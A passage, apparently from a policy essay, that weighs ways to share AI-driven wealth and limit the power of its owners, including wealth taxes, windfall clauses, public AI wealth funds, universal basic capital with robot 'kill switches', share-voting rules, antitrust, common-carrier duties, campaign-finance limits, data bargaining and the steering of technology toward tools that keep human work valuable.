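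Taxes on high incomes did much better. According to ABC News, Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved an 8.4 percent rate above the same level. Californians extended an existing tax on high incomes. But an American shareholder whose stake grows by $10 billion generally owes no income tax on the gain until she sells, so these taxes do much less to slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

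France's National Assembly voted in February 2025 for a minimum tax of 2 percent a year on fortunes above €100 million. The Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted against a similar proposal in October.

Canada tried to tax technology companies where their customers are, with a 3 percent levy on large companies' revenue from Canadian users. It dropped the levy in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The companies could not escape the tax by moving their computers, but their home government could pressure Canada. A small country that taxed foreign AI companies this way could face the same pressure.

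### Voluntary pledges

Even without a tax, AI companies could promise to share their profits. Under a *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world output. The promise costs almost nothing when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. But it takes effect only if the company earns them, so the public would learn whether the company keeps its word only after it has become extraordinarily powerful.

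OpenAI made a related commitment in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and profits beyond investors' limits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of them. The nonprofit now benefits even if the company is only moderately successful, but if OpenAI made the enormous profits it had designed the cap for, most of the money would go to other shareholders.

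## Giving people ownership, and limiting what owners can do

A tax on AI companies, or a promise by the companies to share their profits, leaves the same people running them. Governments could instead give everyone part of the companies, or restrict what owners can do with their power.

### Property-owning democracy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade described something like the neo-feudal future, which he called a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". If automated industries needed few workers, wages would fall, and most people would have to make luxuries for a few immensely rich owners or serve them as butlers and maids.

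A welfare state could tax the owners and support everyone else, but Meade thought the necessary tax rates would discourage work and investment. He also valued property for more than its income, because someone with savings can turn down a bad offer. He preferred a *property-owning democracy*, in which nearly everyone owns a reasonable amount of property and heavy taxes on large inheritances and gifts stop fortunes from building up again.

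The American philosopher John Rawls took up the idea. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he objected that a welfare state can give everyone a decent minimum and still let a small class own nearly all productive property. That class would control the economy and, through it, much of political life. Rawls wanted to spread capital and education widely from the start, so that fewer people would need help later. He also wanted public funding of elections, because he did not think wide ownership alone would keep politics fair.

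Meade and Rawls could count on people's skills as a form of property. Labour-replacing AI would destroy the market value of those skills, so people would need shares or other capital to replace their wages. A nurse who earns $60,000 a year would need $1.2 million of capital at a 5 percent return. If automation raised returns to 20 percent, she would need $300,000, which is still far more than most people own.

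### Ranking the schemes by control

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives them none. A UBI gives them a little, because they can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public, lets the state act as a shareholder too. *Universal basic capital* gives each person income-earning assets of their own. The proposal that gives people the most control also gives each person a "kill switch" that can shut down their part of the machinery.

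| Scheme | Who gets the income | Who votes the shares | Who can take it away | What happens if people sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whoever the donors choose | The donors | The donors | They have nothing to sell |
| UBI | Everyone | The present owners | The legislature | They have no shares to sell, but might borrow against future payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, which may pay a dividend | The state | The legislature | Only the state can sell |
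| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | A government willing to seize private property | Ownership becomes concentrated again |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | Each citizen, who can also stop the machines | Anyone who can disable the switches | The buyer may get the switch too |

Shares have an advantage over taxes when companies can move. If an AI company leaves for another country, the government it leaves may lose the tax revenue, but a shareholder still receives dividends. A country without AI companies could also buy shares in foreign ones, although it would depend on foreign courts to protect its shares.

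A government could hand out cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not want to. People used to living on wages might save too little. A large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Most importantly for the neo-feudal argument, wide ownership may protect everybody from a few people with too much power. Someone who sells her shares to buy a car gives up almost no influence, but if everyone does the same, a small group ends up owning everything.

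The kill switch comes closest to restoring what workers would lose. Suppose a town's 1,000 residents each own one of the 1,000 robots in its factory. If 300 residents switch off their robots, output falls by 30 percent, much as it would in a strike. One resident alone would stop only a thousandth of production, so residents would still need to organise. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests a similar control, a cryptographic key, but with the key the machines would need people's permission to start.

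Trammell and Ho admit that the proposal might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed switch would be immensely risky. A hacker who stole enough codes could shut down a hospital, and an owner who expected a shutdown could keep spare robots elsewhere. Nobody has tried anything like this on a large scale, so there is no evidence that it would work.

### Who votes the shares

Suppose a public fund owns 20 percent of every large AI company. At one of them, the founder owns 25 percent, other investors own 55 percent, and each share carries one vote. A shareholder proposes that the company publish everything it spends on lobbying. The founder votes against the proposal. The other investors split, casting 33 percent of the company's total votes for it and 22 percent against.

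| How the fund's 20 votes are used | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state supports the proposal | 53 | 47 | Passes |
| The state opposes it | 33 | 67 | Fails |
| Citizens vote separately, 30 percent take part, and four-fifths of them support it | 37.8 | 48.2 | Fails |
| Citizens vote separately, all take part, and four-fifths support it | 49 | 51 | Fails |
| Citizens hold a ballot, and the winning side gets all 20 votes | 53 | 47 | Passes |
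| Nobody uses them | 33 | 47 | Fails |

Everyone could receive the same dividend in every row. The state has the most influence because it votes as a block, while citizens who vote separately partly cancel out one another's votes. Letting a national ballot decide how the whole block votes would solve this, but few people would want to vote on hundreds of company resolutions a year.

Leaving the shares unvoted helps the founder, whose 25 percent of the shares becomes 31 percent of the votes cast. Meade nevertheless came to favour a similar arrangement in the 1980s, in which the state would own about half of the country's capital and use the income to pay everyone a dividend, but private shareholders would manage the companies. That might be wise if one fears control of companies by politicians more than control by founders.

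If the founder's shares carried ten votes each, the founder would have 77 percent of the votes, and the proposal would fail however the fund voted. A fund that aims to limit owners' power therefore has to change companies' voting rules as well as buy their shares.

Norway's fund is the best-known example of a state voting its shares. The country's central bank manages it under rules that the finance ministry sets and parliament reviews. The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any one company. It publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. In November 2025, it voted its roughly 1 percent stake in Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. The package passed with more than 75 percent of the votes.

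An investor with small stakes in thousands of companies can object publicly but rarely decides anything. Norway mainly wanted to save its oil money, so its fund's limited control over companies isn't a design failure. But the fund's success at earning money is little evidence that a public fund could control AI companies.

### Public funds for AI

The most ambitious American proposal would give the public much more than 20 percent. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half of the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies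 with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for equal public representation on each company's board.

The fund would start with about $7 trillion. A 5 percent dividend would pay each American slightly more than $1,000 a year, far too little to live on. To pay $12,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion. Unlike a UBI, the fund would therefore affect the distribution of power before it raised incomes much.

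Sanders's announcement also makes the misleading claim that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a shareholder who owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value. A crash would hurt people who had come to rely on the dividend.

President Trump also spoke warmly of public stakes in AI companies that month (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). In July, OpenAI was reported to be discussing a much smaller transfer, a 5 percent stake for the US government (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Such a stake could earn the government a lot of money but would give it little control. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund to help pay for AI infrastructure and share the wealth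 it produces (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

OpenAI's own proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in the firms that use their products, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* points out that the proposal leaves open where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

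Altman's earlier proposal for an American fund would tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own a fifth of each company after about nine years. This would be gentler than taking half at once, but it would give the owners nine years to lobby for repeal.

### Accounts for children

The United States already has a program that could grow into universal basic capital. Asian Journal's *Treasury creates investment accounts for 60 million more children* (2026) reports that nearly 70 million children have Trump Accounts, although their families must claim the accounts to manage them. Under IRS rules, the government puts $1,000 into the account of each eligible citizen born from 2025 to 2028 whose family asks for it. At a return of 7 percent a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child is 18.

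Money in a Trump account can ordinarily go only into certain mutual funds and exchange-traded funds until the year the child turns 18, according to IFEBP's *Departments Issue Proposed Rule on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026). Fund managers normally vote the shares, so the accounts give children some capital but no say in companies. Amodei suggests that if unemployment reaches about 5 percent, more people should be able to have accounts, and the accounts should be able to hold more kinds of assets, including stakes in AI companies. He reserves sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity for unprecedented levels of unemployment.

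Donors have begun to add shares in their own companies to Trump Accounts. Revell reports in *Trump Accounts explained* (2026) that Musk and SpaceX will give every active account two SpaceX shares, worth about $296 at the October price of $147.96 each. Brady explains in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* (2026) that a September rule change lets donors require children to keep such shares for at least five years. Donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their taxable income without paying tax on their gains. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said her own gift would favour children near her home in central Texas, where the company has faced lawsuits and protests.

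These gifts fall between basic capital and philanthropy. Children will own the shares, but donors choose the company and the recipients. A family that receives SpaceX stock also gains a small reason to oppose anything that would hurt SpaceX.

Anthropic has promised 5 percent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. Brady reports that the fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, so its leaders can spend the money as they see fit. At the $2 trillion valuation Brady mentions, 5 percent would be worth $100 billion, or about $294 for each American. The public might benefit greatly from this money but would gain no control over Anthropic.

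### The state as owner

Someone who fears concentrated power should be wary of giving half an industry to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes the proposed commission as having sweeping influence well beyond AI. If a president could dismiss its members, one person might control both the army and the companies that supply its AI. That would move power from one small group to another. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Voters can remove a government but not a founder. But this reply depends on elections continuing to work, which premise 4 puts in doubt.

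A wealth fund could even make premise 4 more likely to come true. A government that lived on dividends from AI companies would be a rentier state. Universal basic capital avoids part of this problem by paying the income to citizens, so the government has to tax them to get some of it back.

Public ownership of AI companies would also make them harder to regulate. If a new safety rule lowered their value by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 for every American. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies like the idea because a government stake might protect them from regulation and Chinese competition.

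Norway offers some evidence for this worry. In November 2025, its parliament paused the fund's practice of excluding companies on ethical grounds while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. Norway owned only a tiny fraction of each company, but the shares had become a big part of the fund's wealth, and it was reluctant to give them up.

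Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, raises a different objection: AI companies are unlike the oil industries that finance the funds in Norway and Alaska. An oil field stays where it is and may produce for decades, whereas an AI company could lose most of its value in a year if a rival or a free model overtook it. A fund with shares in many industries, as OpenAI suggests, would be safer but would have less influence over the companies that matter most.

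### Small shareholders and people who sell

Giving shares to individuals keeps the shares out of the government's hands, but small shareholders seldom control companies. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means pointed out in 1932 that when thousands of people own a company, its managers can run it largely as they like. Each shareholder has too little at stake to study what the managers are doing. Individual Americans vote only about 30 percent of the shares they own directly. People who own shares through index funds usually leave the voting to the firms that run the funds. Three of these firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies.

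Basic capital held through index funds could make incomes more equal while giving a few fund managers enormous power. Citizens could avoid this by joining associations that voted their shares together, much as a union bargains for its members. They would also need protection from insiders. If a company doubled its share count by issuing new shares to its founder, everyone else would keep their shares but own half as large a fraction of the company.

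People also sell their shares. If a tenth of the remaining shareholders sold out every year, only 35 percent of the original owners would still own shares after ten years. Many Russians sold early after the government began giving almost every citizen a voucher in 1992 to exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising fast, and many people sold their vouchers for cash or handed them to investment funds that collapsed. Within a few years, managers and a small group of financiers controlled the most valuable companies. The sales were only part of the reason, because the financiers got some of the biggest oil and metal companies through rigged auctions in 1995.

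A ban on sales can prevent this. In 1971, Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new Native-owned corporations. Each person who enrolled typically received 100 shares, which they could not sell for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Shareholders elect the directors, and many receive dividends, though the amounts vary widely. The corporations have given a scattered population lasting control over land and businesses, although their members had much more in common than citizenship.

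The drawback of a ban on selling is that owners must keep their shares even if the company does badly. Brady points out that the five-year bar on selling donated stock could leave millions of children in that position. A ban is easier to defend for shares in a diversified fund than for shares in one company.

Individual ownership seems harder to take away than a payment. From 2002, Britain gave each newborn at least £250 in a Child Trust Fund. A new government stopped the payments in 2011 to save money, but children who already had accounts kept them. Hundreds of thousands of young adults have never claimed their money, which shows why automatic payment matters.

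### Antitrust

Governments can also limit owners' power without taking their wealth. Antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and mergers, addresses premise 2 because it can stop a few people from controlling an essential industry. Carvalho argues that this was its original purpose. When Senator John Sherman proposed the first federal antitrust law in 1890, he said Americans should not endure "a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities. Since the 1970s, regulators have mostly asked whether a merger would hurt consumers, for example by raising prices.

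The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. In a market with four equal companies, it is $4 \times 25^2 = 2{,}500$. If two of them merge, it rises to 3,750, which would alarm a regulator. But if an AI company bought a power station, a railway and a newspaper, the measure would not change in any of those markets, even though the company's owner would be much more powerful.

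Carvalho therefore wants regulators to trace who controls what across the whole economy. Suppose an investor owns 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of these buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion in total but is entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits. A regulator that looked only at the investor's wealth would miss most of this power.

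The record of antitrust is mixed. In 1911, the US Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller kept his stake in each, and became even richer when their share prices rose. After the Second World War, the American occupation of Japan dissolved the family holding companies that had dominated its economy, and Japan became a stable democracy. But the occupation also rewrote the constitution and redistributed farmland, so nobody can say how much the break-ups contributed.

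Recent cases suggest that courts may be too slow for AI. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had by then started to compete with search. Carvalho expects the biggest obstacle to be AI companies' spending on lobbying and lawyers, and thinks citizens may have to rely on rival members of the elite to oppose the companies.

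Even perfect competition would not affect premises 3 and 4. If twenty AI companies competed to replace a bookkeeper, she would lose her job sooner than if one company charged a monopoly price.

### Duties to serve everyone

A government can leave a monopoly in place and require it to serve all customers on fair terms. Lawyers call a business under this duty a *common carrier*. Brady reports that some people expect leading AI companies to be regulated like public utilities, with independent audits and dividends for the public. A duty to serve would answer the part of premise 2 about refusing service. The insurer that replaced 900 claims handlers with AI would have less to fear if its supplier needed a lawful reason to cut it off.

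American railways show that such rules can work if someone enforces them. In the nineteenth century, railways gave Standard Oil secret discounts that its smaller rivals could not get. Congress banned unfair discrimination in 1887, but the discounts continued until it strengthened the law in 1903 and 1906.

Enforcement would be harder for AI, because a shipper can see whether a train arrives, but poor service from AI agents is harder to detect. An AI company must also be able to refuse people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and it could use safety as an excuse to drop a critic. Regulators would need to test the service that different customers receive and hear appeals quickly. If they did, the duty would protect businesses and countries that buy AI, but not people who can't afford it.

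### Limits on political money

Campaign finance rules target the link between wealth and government, so they address premise 2 and make premise 4 somewhat less likely. The evidence for them is better than for most of the alternatives. When Brazil capped spending in mayoral elections, the economists Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão found that stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made it harder for sitting mayors to win reelection. But the caps applied to ordinary local politicians, not to people with trillions of dollars.

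In the United States, the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that limits on campaign spending violate free speech. Its 2010 decision in *Citizens United* extended this protection to companies' independent spending, and another court's ruling that year led to super PACs. Congress could still require donors to reveal their names, but capping their spending would take a new ruling or a constitutional amendment.

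Cities and states can instead give ordinary people money to spend on politics. Since 2017, Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office, and the number of donors has risen sharply. People cannot spend these vouchers on rent, as they could a basic income. Giving every American adult $100 in vouchers for each national election would provide about $26 billion in total, over 100 times what AI donors gave for the 2026 midterms. Most people would probably not use their vouchers, but a small fraction could still match the industry's donations.

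Carvalho suggests filling some public offices by lot, as ancient Athens did. Many countries still choose juries this way. Someone chosen at random owes nothing to campaign donors. Carvalho accepts that such people might know less and would not have to answer to voters at the next election. Lobbyists could also try to influence them once they were in office. Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France have mostly given advice, so they provide little evidence about how people chosen by lot would handle real power over a rich industry.

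### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues want groups of writers, researchers and other producers of information to demand limits on what AI companies do with their work and reports on how they use it, as well as payment. They doubt that regulation alone can achieve this, because AI companies have so much political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. Their proposal would partly answer premise 3, since people could withhold data instead of labour.

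Similar bargaining has produced money but little control. A 2023 Canadian law required large platforms to bargain with news publishers. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Meta could do this because it needed the publishers less than they needed its readers.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, after downloading pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal. The authors had leverage because the company had broken copyright law, and another company could avoid that liability by buying one copy of each book. Data bargaining would work best for information that AI companies cannot buy once or generate themselves, such as new medical records.

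### Steering the technology

The other measures are meant to change who benefits from the technology, without changing the technology itself. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies can also choose which machines to develop. According to Carvalho's summary of their historical account, new technology raises wages only if it makes workers more useful or workers have enough power to claim part of the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson want AI developers to aim for "machine usefulness", meaning tools that help people do more.

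In the translator example, AI that raises her output from $100 to $140 an hour improves her position, while AI that raises what the agency can earn without her makes it worse. Both may come from the same research, but developers can choose which to build and sell. Steering answers premise 1 by keeping human work valuable, and premise 3 follows from that. *The Intelligence Curse* supports a similar policy, partly because Drago and Laine think societies eventually give in to economic incentives. If so, changing the technology may have a more lasting effect than asking powerful people to resist those incentives.

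Governments can influence the choice. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the late 2010s the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent, but equipment and software at about 5 percent. A company could therefore save money by automating a job even if the machine was slightly worse than the worker. Bringing the rates closer together would reduce that incentive. Governments can also pay for research, as they did for solar power, which became much cheaper after decades of public support.

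AI tools can help workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer service agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 percent on average. Less experienced agents gained most. But the assistant had learned from records of successful agents' conversations, and a company could use such records to train an AI that answers customers alone and may eventually replace the agents.

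*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes favouring AI tools over AI agents that act on their own. But companies buy agents because agents need less human help. Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness, so they were mostly considering machines that still left people plenty of work. If machines do leave people that much work, a modest change in taxes or research could keep many jobs worthwhile.

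Labour-replacing AI would make steering much more expensive. Suppose AI can handle an insurance claim for $5, while a worker using an AI tool costs $30 and does no better. A government could ban the cheaper method or pay the extra $25 to keep the worker employed. Either way, the job would depend on the government's support, so the worker would have little more leverage than someone on a basic income.
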